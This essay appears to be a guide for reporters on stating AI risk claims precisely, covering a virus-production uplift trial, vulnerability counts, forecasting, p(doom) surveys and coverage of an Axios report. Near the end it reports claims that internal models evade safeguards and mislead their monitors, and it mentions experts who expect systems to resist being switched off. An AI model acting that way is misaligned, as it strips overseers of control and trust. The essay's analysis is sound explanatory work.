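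Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the practical part in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic code. The researchers decided in advance that their main result would be how many people completed the core series of tasks.

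Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) did. The difference was not statistically significant. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 76% of the time.

"AI gave novices no significant help" is a fair summary of that result, but "AI poses no biological risk" doesn't follow from it. With only nine completions in the trial, even a large effect could have gone undetected. If AI really doubled the completion rate from 6% to 12%, a trial of this size would show a significant difference at most about a quarter of the time.

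Other results suggested a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Hong and colleagues combined the data from different tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 of 100 novices would succeed at such a task without AI, the best estimate is that 28 would succeed with it, with an interval from about 15 to 52. The trial is therefore compatible with AI slightly hindering people or more than doubling their chances of success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

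The trial also can't show what would happen with newer models, trained biologists or people who have spent months learning how to use AI. It measured only how much AI added to the risk from novices, which was not zero before, since five people completed the core tasks without AI. The trial is still a better guide than AISI's result to what people can do in a laboratory, but AISI's result is better for judging whether they can write a plan. A report that a model "can help make a virus" should specify whether the test measured laboratory work or written plans.

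### "Thousands of vulnerabilities"

Anthropic wrote in its April announcement of Project Glasswing that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Large counts like this leave out how many of the flaws someone has confirmed, how serious they are, and how many an older tool would have found.

In a May 2026 update on the project, Anthropic said it had used the model to examine more than 1,000 open-source software projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had by then checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were high or critical.

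A journalist could put any of these numbers in a headline, but they measure different things, and the largest is 21 times the smallest. The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it often overrated the severity. Of the checked reports, 91% described real flaws, but only 62% described flaws that were high or critical. If the unchecked reports are similar, the total would be about 3,900 serious flaws, so "thousands" was a reasonable estimate, although the confirmed number in these projects was about 1,100. The estimate would be too high if the reviewers had checked the most convincing reports first.

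Severity ratings describe a hazard, not a risk. A critical flaw in a program three people use may matter less than a moderate one in every web browser. The number of flaws developers have fixed also matters, because until the flaws are fixed, a list that helps defenders could also help an attacker who obtains it.

The hardest question is what older tools would have found. If Heron finds 100 flaws in a program, and last year's model finds 70 of them on the same code with the same budget, Heron's contribution is the other 30. Without that second run, nobody can tell whether the new model is better or whether people have only now paid for a thorough search. The security firm XBOW compared Mythos Preview with an older model, and The Decoder reports that the newer one missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities. Readers also need the base rate, because that figure could mean that the number missed fell from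 50 in 100 to 29, or from 5 in 100 to about 3.

### Reporting standards and the risk of publishing too much

Reporters can only pass on details that evaluators publish. AISI's April post on Mythos Preview contained most of what a reader needs, including the number of attempts, the token limit, the comparison with other models and the absence of defenders. It did not mention whether Anthropic's safeguards were active, though the December post did. A common standard would make such gaps easier to notice.

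In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. It includes a three-page template for developers, who have to explain which threat a test is relevant to, how they built and scored it, and how they tried to get the model's best performance. They also have to report the results for the model and any human comparison group, and how those results affected their conclusions.

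The template would have to change for other fields. A hacking test, for example, needs details about defenders and alerts that a set of biology questions doesn't. The template also can't make a test good. A company could fill in every line for an easy test that has little to do with the threat. But an outsider could then see that the test was easy, which is hard when the company publishes only a score.

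The main objection to fuller reporting is that it could help attackers. A complete account of a hacking test might include the instructions that worked best, and one of a biology test might show where novices usually go wrong. Publishing the questions also spoils the test, because later models may learn the answers in training.

This is a good reason to keep some details private, but it doesn't apply to most of what a reader needs. An attacker would probably gain little from learning that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, or that nobody was defending the network. The cost of a run is a harder case. Knowing that a successful attack cost $168 helps defenders judge how urgent their repairs are, but it could also encourage a criminal who had expected to pay much more. AISI published the figure, which seems right because anyone with access to a similar model could soon find it out.

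For details that really are sensitive, a developer can publish a summary and show the rest to an outside evaluator. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received confidential information from OpenAI, including the model's unedited reasoning, but the non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve the final post. METR said they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR had not changed any conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

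Software flaws allow another solution, because they usually don't need to be kept secret once developers have fixed them. In their April post about Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of reports on flaws they could not yet describe. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a document. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but anyone can later check that the published document matches it. This lets Anthropic prove that it had a report in April without telling attackers what was in it. Until the company releases the report, readers still have to take its word for how serious the flaw is.

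## Stating a probability that can be checked

A good description of a test covers what a model did, but not how likely anyone is to come to harm. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a senior AI safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. This is much more specific than "dangerous", but Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what a sensible estimate of this kind would even look like.

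Harford describes how Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, remedies vague forecasts by tying them to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. This doesn't work well for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check, so it is easier to start with a smaller harm.

### The parts of a forecast

Suppose 750 towns run the old pump controller that Heron, the invented hacking model, can break into. A forecaster might write: "There is a 20% chance that at least one of these towns will lose its water for 24 hours or more in 2027 because of an attack in which someone used Heron. This assumes that the company keeps its access limits and filter in place all year. The national cyber agency's public incident reports, as they stand on 30 June 2028, will decide whether it happened." The forecast has six parts:

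- The event is an outage of at least 24 hours, caused by an attack in which someone used Heron.
- The dates run from 1 January to 31 December 2027.
- The condition is that the safeguards stay in place. If a thief copies the model in March, the forecast is void, not wrong.
- The reference class, the set of cases the probability is about, is all 750 towns over one year. The chance for any single town is far smaller.
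- The resolution criteria, the rule for deciding whether the event happened, name a source and a date for checking it.
- The probability is 20%.

Decision analysts check the wording of a forecast with the clairvoyant test. A forecast passes if someone who knew every future fact could tell whether it came true without asking what the forecaster meant. "Heron will soon cause a serious incident" fails because she would have to ask what counts as soon, as serious and as causing. A warning from the AI researcher Paul Christiano also fails. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term".

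More knowledge doesn't help with this problem. The LessWrong forum post *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* describes a hypothetical reasoner who can predict the position of every atom in some future year, but would still have to ask whether that arrangement counts as "doom".

A forecast can pass the clairvoyant test and still be hard to check. The clairvoyant would know if an attacker had secretly used Heron, but the cyber agency might never find out. The resolution criteria therefore change the question slightly, from whether an attack happened to whether the agency reported one. If the agency usually can't tell which model an attacker used, the forecaster should give a lower probability or choose a better source.

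Real forecasts about AI can come close to this standard. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) said 70%. The event has a size and a deadline, but "AI-driven" still needs a rule for cases in which AI played only a small part. A headline reading "62% chance of AI catastrophe" would hide that a single accident with 50 deaths would be enough.

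### Scoring forecasts with the Brier score

Once the deadline has passed, anyone can score the forecast. The usual method is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p-o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If a town loses its water because of Heron, the 20% forecast scores $(0.2-1)^2 = 0.64$. If no town does, it scores $(0.2-0)^2 = 0.04$. Neither result shows much on its own, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. To judge a forecaster, people average the scores from many forecasts.

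The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is $q$, a forecast of $p$ scores on average

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. With a true chance of 20%, a forecast of 20% averages 0.16. Someone who plays the danger down to 0% averages 0.20, and someone who exaggerates it to 50% averages 0.25. A company that wanted stricter or looser rules could still shade its forecasts, but its average score would get worse, whereas nobody can score it for calling Heron "dangerous".

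The score also rewards people who can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose two out of ten possible events happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 20% chance averages 0.16. A forecaster who gave 80% to the two that happened and 5% to the other eight averages 0.01. Both expected about two events, but the second forecaster knew much more about which ones to prepare for.

### Experiments with words and numbers

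Printing a number beside a phrase helps readers understand it. Since the confusion over Sherman Kent's "serious possibility", US intelligence agencies have adopted a standard scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports containing phrases like this. They randomly assigned each person to one of four formats: the official range in brackets after the phrase, a link to a table of ranges, the range shown when the mouse moved over the phrase, or no numbers.

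Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the phrase could mean, and the researchers measured how far this range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, that range would share 10 percentage points with the official one. Together the two ranges cover 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or about 53%.

Overlap averaged 66% for people who saw the numbers in brackets and 32% for those who saw no numbers. The other two formats helped much less, perhaps because readers had to do something to see the numbers. In an earlier study of climate reports, people opened the table of definitions only about one time in eight.

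Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought this way of measuring overlap was unfair to precise readers. The official range for "likely" is 55% to 80%, and someone who took it to mean 60% to 75% scored only 60%, even though their whole range was inside the official one. Mandel and Irwin re-analysed the data, measuring how much of each reader's range fell inside the official range. The averages rose to 82% with brackets, 51% without numbers, and about 60% for each of the other two formats.

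The absolute figures therefore depend a good deal on the measure, but brackets did much better on both. People who could see the official range still didn't fully adopt it. Some may have answered with their own estimate because they thought the writer had misjudged the probability.

In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), Mandel and Irwin also compared words, numbers and a combination of the two on a scale used by NATO, in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers worked better than words, and the combination worked no better than numbers alone. A writer who has a number should therefore print it, and can add the phrase for readers who like words, but should not expect it to make the meaning clearer.

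A phrase can also lose information that the forecaster had. On the US intelligence scale, a 6% chance and a 19% chance are both "very unlikely", although the second is about three times as high. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to the levels that common phrases express, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. This is good evidence that forecasters' finer distinctions contained real knowledge, at least for political questions with known answers, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1% chance of human extinction from a 2% chance.

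*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 people that tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust. Putting a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain tended to reduce it more. These experiments used figures such as unemployment, so people may react differently to a range for the chance of a disaster.

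### How a number can mislead

A numerical probability can still be ambiguous if the forecaster leaves out the reference class, which is what the percentage is a percentage of. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a 30% chance of rain means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 3 out of 10 days with conditions like these. A majority chose this answer only in New York. People in the European cities tended to think that it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area.

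For AI, the chance of success in one attempt is especially easy to confuse with the chance over many. Suppose Heron's company reports that a forbidden request has a 1% chance of getting past its filter. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, just as a 1% yearly risk becomes about 63% over a century.

A spokesman's claim that the filter stops 99% of forbidden requests could be accurate even if a critic is right that a persistent attacker will probably get through.

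However, the attempts may not be independent. If the filter always blocks 99 kinds of request and always misses one, an attacker who repeats a blocked request 100 times will fail every time, while one who tries all 100 kinds is certain to succeed. Neither has a 63% chance, because the 1% is the share of request kinds that get through, not the chance that each attempt succeeds.

The forecast about the 750 towns could cause the same trouble. If each town has a chance of 3 in 10,000 per year, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one town loses its water is

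$$1-0.9997^{750} \approx 20\%$$

A mayor should care about the first figure and a national official about the second. A newspaper that told the town's residents they had a "20% risk of losing water" would overstate their risk by a factor of more than 600. Attacks on different towns may be linked, because a criminal who has learned to attack one controller can easily attack others. If one criminal tended to hit many towns at once, the chance that at least one town loses water would be lower than 20%, but many more towns would lose water in a bad year.

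The deadline also changes what a probability means. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the forecast of more than 10% both for extinction "this decade" and for extinction within the next decade. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) uses the earlier deadline. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance works out to about 1% a year over ten years, but about 2.4% a year between September 2026 and the end of 2030.

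The reporters may have combined two people's statements. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability but a later deadline. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* instead kept the ten years but attributed the 10% to Coxon.

### What "doom" covers in p(doom)

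People who work on AI often call such a number their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". According to L'Express, a programmer in Boston may have coined the term in 2009, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later made it popular. Published figures differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

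Estimates vary partly because people count different things as doom. The table gives estimates reported by Harford, The Irish Times and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about surveys of AI researchers.

| Who gave the estimate | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | All humans die | Within ten years | More than 10% |
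| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | None | 10% (median) |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | Most of humanity dies | 2200 | 30.5% |
| Study with 89 superforecasters and other experts | At least 10% of people die | End of the century | 2.1% |
| The same study | Extinction | End of the century | 0.38% |
| AI forecasters in a project that Tetlock is part of | About a billion people die | 2050 | Less than 5% |

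The estimates in the table are all answers to different questions. In the study with superforecasters, the group's estimate was 2.1% for 10% of people dying and 0.38% for extinction, and a newspaper could report either number as the group's p(doom). Hubinger's event is the most extreme in the table and has the earliest deadline, which should make it the least likely, but he gave it one of the highest probabilities. He and the superforecasters clearly differ in what they think is likely to happen, not only in their definitions.

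### How the wording of a survey changes the answer

In its 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts tested three wordings of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", giving different versions to different people. The 2,778 respondents were researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

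| What the question asked about | People asked | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which advances in AI could cause the outcome, so the second probability can't logically be higher than the first. Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. But naming a cause apparently made the outcome seem more likely, perhaps because it gave people a story to imagine. A reporter could also give the answer to the first question as either 5%, the median, or 16%, the average, which is higher because a minority of researchers are very worried.

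Other changes had larger effects. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an occupation seems to be little more than a set of tasks. On the task question, people who were given a probability and asked for the year reached 50% after 17 years, while people who were given a year and asked for the probability reached it after 34.

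The survey also cites a study in which the wording mattered far more. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question. People gave much lower estimates when the researchers had first shown them the odds of other rare events. Someone who has never thought about the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million may write "1%" to mean "very small". AI researchers are used to numbers, so the effect on them may be weaker.

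Portfolio reports that in the next survey, from December 2024, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%. AI Impacts had asked the same question before, so this may be a real change of opinion. But only 10% of the people invited replied, and the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 question.

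Who is asked, and what they are told to assume, can change a result even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers to a version of the AI Impacts question from people who came to hear Soares talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. This version added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from around 50% to around 70%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend such a talk are unlikely to be typical.

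Participants also had to choose from seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". Someone who thought the chance was one in a million had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 4%, and the analysis counted both as 2.5%. The 0.38% estimate from the study with superforecasters would also fall in that range, and so would one ten times as high.

### Building a probability of cyber misuse from its parts

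Researchers can also divide a harm into steps and estimate each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by researchers from SaferAI and other organisations, presents nine such models. The researchers broke each type of attack into stages and examined how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models acting as experts estimated these quantities from AI systems' scores on hacking tests. The researchers then used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random from the estimates thousands of times, to produce a range of possible results.

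Heron can show how the uncertainty builds up. Suppose experts give these ranges, and are 90% sure of each:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who use Heron in a year | 5 | 50 |
| Attacks by each attacker | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Damage from a successful attack | $1 million | $10 million |

Multiplying the four low values gives damage of $50,000 a year, and multiplying the four high values gives $500 million. That interval is too wide, because all four estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the width in powers of ten is the square root of the sum of the squared widths. Each input spans one power of ten, so the result spans

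$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2+1^2}=2$$

powers of ten. The middle estimate is $5 million a year, with a 90% interval from $0.5 million to $50 million. The average is about $13 million, well above the middle estimate, because a few very bad years pull it up. An insurer would need the average, so a report that gives only "a best estimate of $5 million" could lead it to charge too little.

Even this hundredfold interval may be too narrow. The experts might all have overestimated how well Heron works outside the laboratory, in which case their errors would not be independent. They might also have left out a type of attack. Such a model is useful mainly because it shows people where they disagree. If two experts disagree only about the number of attackers, they know which evidence to look for.

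Reasoning through several steps also makes high confidence hard to reach. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied arguments that a model is too weak to add an unacceptable hacking risk. They examined a fragment of one argument with seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each, since

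$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

If the developer were 95% confident in each component, it would be only about 70% confident in the conclusion. This assumes that the components are independent, and a developer with several separate arguments for the same conclusion could be more confident. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that a developer could claim that the probability of hacking damage above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage, rather than that a model poses no hacking risk. The claim about probability is weaker, but it is easier to support and more informative.

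### The charge of false precision

Many critics think a figure such as 10% for human extinction is a guess that looks like a measurement. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) makes this case in detail. It argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar cases, as car insurers do; by calculating from a reliable theory; or by reporting a personal judgement.

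Extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases. People have suggested extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but the essay points out that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no theory for calculating the probability, whereas the probability of an asteroid impact can partly be calculated from theory. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and the essay argues that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a judgement it can't justify to them. The essay doesn't object to forecasting in general, and one of its authors advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

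Two longtime critics of environmental alarm argued in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026 that people should examine each route to catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims about it. They also think extinction is the wrong standard. They cite a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or even billions. Readers could therefore be badly wrong to feel reassured by a forecast that the chance of extinction is tiny, even if the forecast is correct.

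These criticisms are strong, but they don't show that the risk is low. If nobody can know the probability, it could be higher or lower than 10%. Governments also have to decide what to do before the question is settled, and a government that takes no precautions because the probability is unknown does the same thing as one that thinks the probability is very small.

Forecasters can avoid some false precision by giving a range, though the ends of the range may also be guesses. Hart and colleagues treat an approximate probability, such as "between 1% and 20%", as a separate and legitimate way to express uncertainty. *We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, accepts numbers for AI risk as long as everyone understands that they express personal confidence and not mathematical odds. Whether a range is useful depends on the decision. "Between 1% and 20%" is enough to justify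 a precaution that is worthwhile above 0.1%, but not to decide on one that is worthwhile only above 5%.

Even a low guess at the probability can have large consequences when the harm is extreme. A 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8 million expected deaths, which would justify almost any expense. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns about such arithmetic, because an outcome's severity is little evidence of its probability. A forecaster who wants governments to act on a very small probability should therefore explain why it is 0.1% rather than 0.0001%.

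When forecasters give reasons for a probability, other people have something to check. The survey of 111 AI experts that cites Yampolskiy and LeCun found that the experts' beliefs tended to fall into two groups. Some saw AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. If a forecaster says "10%, mainly because I expect systems to resist being switched off" rather than only "10%", researchers have a claim they can investigate now.

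In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had no past cases to go on, but Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others settled the question by calculating that the nuclear reactions could not release energy faster than the air would lose it. They could do this because they had a good theory of the reactions. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a future system will behave, so their reasoning can narrow the disagreement but probably can't end it.

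Superforecasters have also earned some trust by predicting many events accurately, but mostly events that happen fairly often and within a few years. Track records are much less informative for rare events. Suppose 100 independent disasters each have a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 1% for all of them while another says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better Brier score despite giving a tenth of the true probability every time.

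For extinction there is only one case, and people can observe only one of its outcomes. Suppose a reader thinks two forecasters are equally credible, one of whom gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade and the other 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, the reader's confidence in the first forecaster should fall from 50% only to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.999}\approx47\%$$

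Ten years of waiting would barely help her choose between two estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

A more practical approach is to forecast smaller harms that might come first. Harford describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can see whether the smaller disasters happen and then judge which forecasters to trust about the larger ones. This would work best if large disasters are bigger versions of small ones, as when a local water outage becomes a national one. It would help much less if extinction required a kind of AI system that nobody has built yet, because accurate forecasts about today's systems might then be weak evidence that a forecaster is right about that one.

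## Rewriting a vague risk claim, step by step

A writer can replace "dangerous" with a threshold, a test result or a probability, but first has to work out which one fits the sentence. One way is to ban the word and see what people say instead. A blogger and an academic philosopher have each described this method.

### Banning the word

In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea from Taboo, a party game in which a player gets a partner to guess a word without saying it or several related words. A player whose word is "baseball" can't say "bat", "hit" or "sport", so she has to describe what people do on the field.

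His main example is an old argument about whether a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound. Albert says it does, and Barry says it doesn't. When they can't use the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, Barry says that nobody hears it, and they no longer disagree. But changing their words won't resolve a disagreement about what will happen, such as when Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry expects him to live.

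The ban also covers short synonyms and newly invented replacements, so a writer who changes "dangerous" to "unsafe" hasn't done the exercise. Yudkowsky asks people to describe what they could observe and what would cause it. He admits this takes more effort than defining the term, as people usually do.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a similar test for whether a dispute is verbal, meaning that it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. The people involved stop using the word and look for another sentence that they disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough guide, a sentence is part of the dispute if settling it either way would also settle the original question for reasonable people. If they find one, they disagree about more than the word, but if they can't, the dispute was probably only verbal.

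Suppose Priya says that Heron, the fictional hacking model, is dangerous, and Colin says it isn't. The table shows five ways their argument could go once they stop using the word "dangerous".

| Priya | Colin | What they still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| "Heron can break into an old pump controller." | "The chance that it cuts off a town is 3 in 10,000 a year." | Nothing, if each accepts the other's sentence |
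| "Attackers can easily get round Heron's filter." | "Hardly any attacker can." | A fact, which tests of the filter could help settle |
| "Heron can break into a controller, and its filter is weak." | "An outage is very unlikely, because the filter is strong." | Only the filter, since she was describing a hazard and he a risk |
| "Heron could do serious damage." | "The damage wouldn't be serious." | Unclear until they ban "serious" too |
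| "Nobody should expose a town to that chance without asking." | "A chance that small needs no permission." | Values |

If Priya and Colin also ban "should", "fair" and "acceptable" and then run out of things to say, that doesn't show they agree. Chalmers points out that if a language had only one moral word, "good", people who banned it might be unable to state a moral disagreement they still had. He thinks such cases are rare in English.

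People can also seem to agree only because they use the same word. Priya and Colin might both call Heron dangerous, though she fears that criminals will use it and he fears that it will escape its owner's control. They could both support a new law, then discover that it deals with only one of these problems.

Sometimes the word itself matters. If a waterworks has a contract that lets it return any "dangerous" software, its lawyers have to settle what "dangerous" means in the contract, even if everyone agrees about what Heron can do. Chalmers makes the same point about "murder" in law and "torture" in politics.

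He presents the test as a rule of thumb, and philosophers still argue about what it detects. *Merely Verbal Disputes* (Jenkins, 2013) finds problems with existing accounts and proposes another. A reporter can use the test without settling that debate, because any disagreement it uncovers is worth investigating.

For a news story, the exercise becomes a procedure:

1. Find the earliest version of the claim and note who made it.
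2. Ban the verdict and its synonyms, such as "unsafe", "risky" and "alarming".
3. Answer the eight checklist questions from what the source reports.
4. Mark each answer as on the record, from unnamed sources, or unknown.
5. Put the unknowns to people who might have the answers.
6. Write the new version, and leave whatever is still unknown as unknown.
7. Try it on readers.

### From "too unsafe" to "too dangerous"

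The Axios report of 24 November 2026 on unreleased AI models is good practice because many outlets retold it in their own words. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They say many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models.

Axios described this in two ways. The title for search engines and social media was that employees "fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release", while the headline on the page was "models too powerful to ever release". "Powerful" and "unsafe" mean different things here, as they did in the coverage of Mythos. "Ever" also makes the problem sound permanent, although Mills reports that some insiders believe it can be fixed.

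Some retellings stayed close to this. Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release* kept "powerful", and Daily Sabah was milder than Axios, describing employees as "questioning whether" the technology had become too powerful for public deployment.

Others switched to "dangerous". IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* attributed to Axios a warning that the models were "too dangerous to release safely". The strongest version was a blog headline, Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Mills had written that the models were difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. The headline omits the tests and replaces Mills's hedged wording with "Can’t Control".

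The full headline of Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) also puts "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, so a reader would assume that a staff member said it. In the article, the words appear in a social media post by The Tennessee Holler, a progressive outlet reacting to the news.

This doesn't mean Axios never used "too dangerous to release". Anyone making that claim should first search the whole article, both titles, and any earlier versions, because editors can change a story after publication.

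Retellings can also omit facts that are easy to find. The Axios report mentions the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IBTimes UK said its "supplied material" gave no date or model names for the incident. Freedom Bunker, despite its alarming headline, dated the incident to July and named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved.

### What people asked for

The same report led people to demand quite different things, and Raw Story collected many of the reactions. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted more oversight of AI laboratories and wanted the public to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year when "the alarm is nearly universal". His claim of near-universal alarm goes beyond the report, in which some insiders think the problem can be solved. Neera Tanden, a former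 White House adviser, wrote that companies shouldn't release a technology no one can control. The activist Melanie D'Arrigo wrote "Pull the plug", and the campaigner Shannon Watts thought Democrats in Congress should make the subject a priority.

Tom's Hardware quoted Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, as saying that "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe. He also called the fears a distraction. D'Arrigo might agree with his first statement but think the models have already proved unsafe, so the two could accept the same rule and still disagree about what to do.

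According to Mills, OpenAI replied that its new safety rules might delay some models. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic also questioned the focus on release, saying "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If that is right, Tanden's rule wouldn't be enough, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, as the Hugging Face hack showed.

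IBTimes UK also reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price in premarket trading that day. It didn't say why, and the timing alone doesn't establish a cause.

### The Axios report against the checklist

The table applies the checklist to the report's account of the problem and to the companies' replies, but not to the closing passage on possible solutions.

| Question | What the report gives | Where it comes from | What is missing |
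|---|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Models evade safeguards and mislead the people monitoring them | Unnamed sources | What a release would do to people outside the companies |
| To whom? | Hugging Face, in an earlier hack | Public record | Who might suffer next |
| Caused by what? | The models themselves | Unnamed sources | Whether staff are also worried about misuse |
| How severe? | No amount | None | Deaths, injuries or money lost |
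| How likely? | Control is "difficult, if not impossible" in tests | Unnamed sources | The number of tests and failures, and the chance of harm |
| Over what period? | No dates for future harm | None | Whether the fear is about next month or next decade |
| With which safeguards? | New requirements at OpenAI | OpenAI spokesperson | Which safeguards were running in the tests |
| Compared with what? | "Far more powerful" than released models | Unnamed sources | Which models, and on which tests |

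The first answer describes a behaviour but not yet a harm. A model that hides its reasoning from a tester doesn't hurt anyone by doing so, though it may make later harm harder to prevent.

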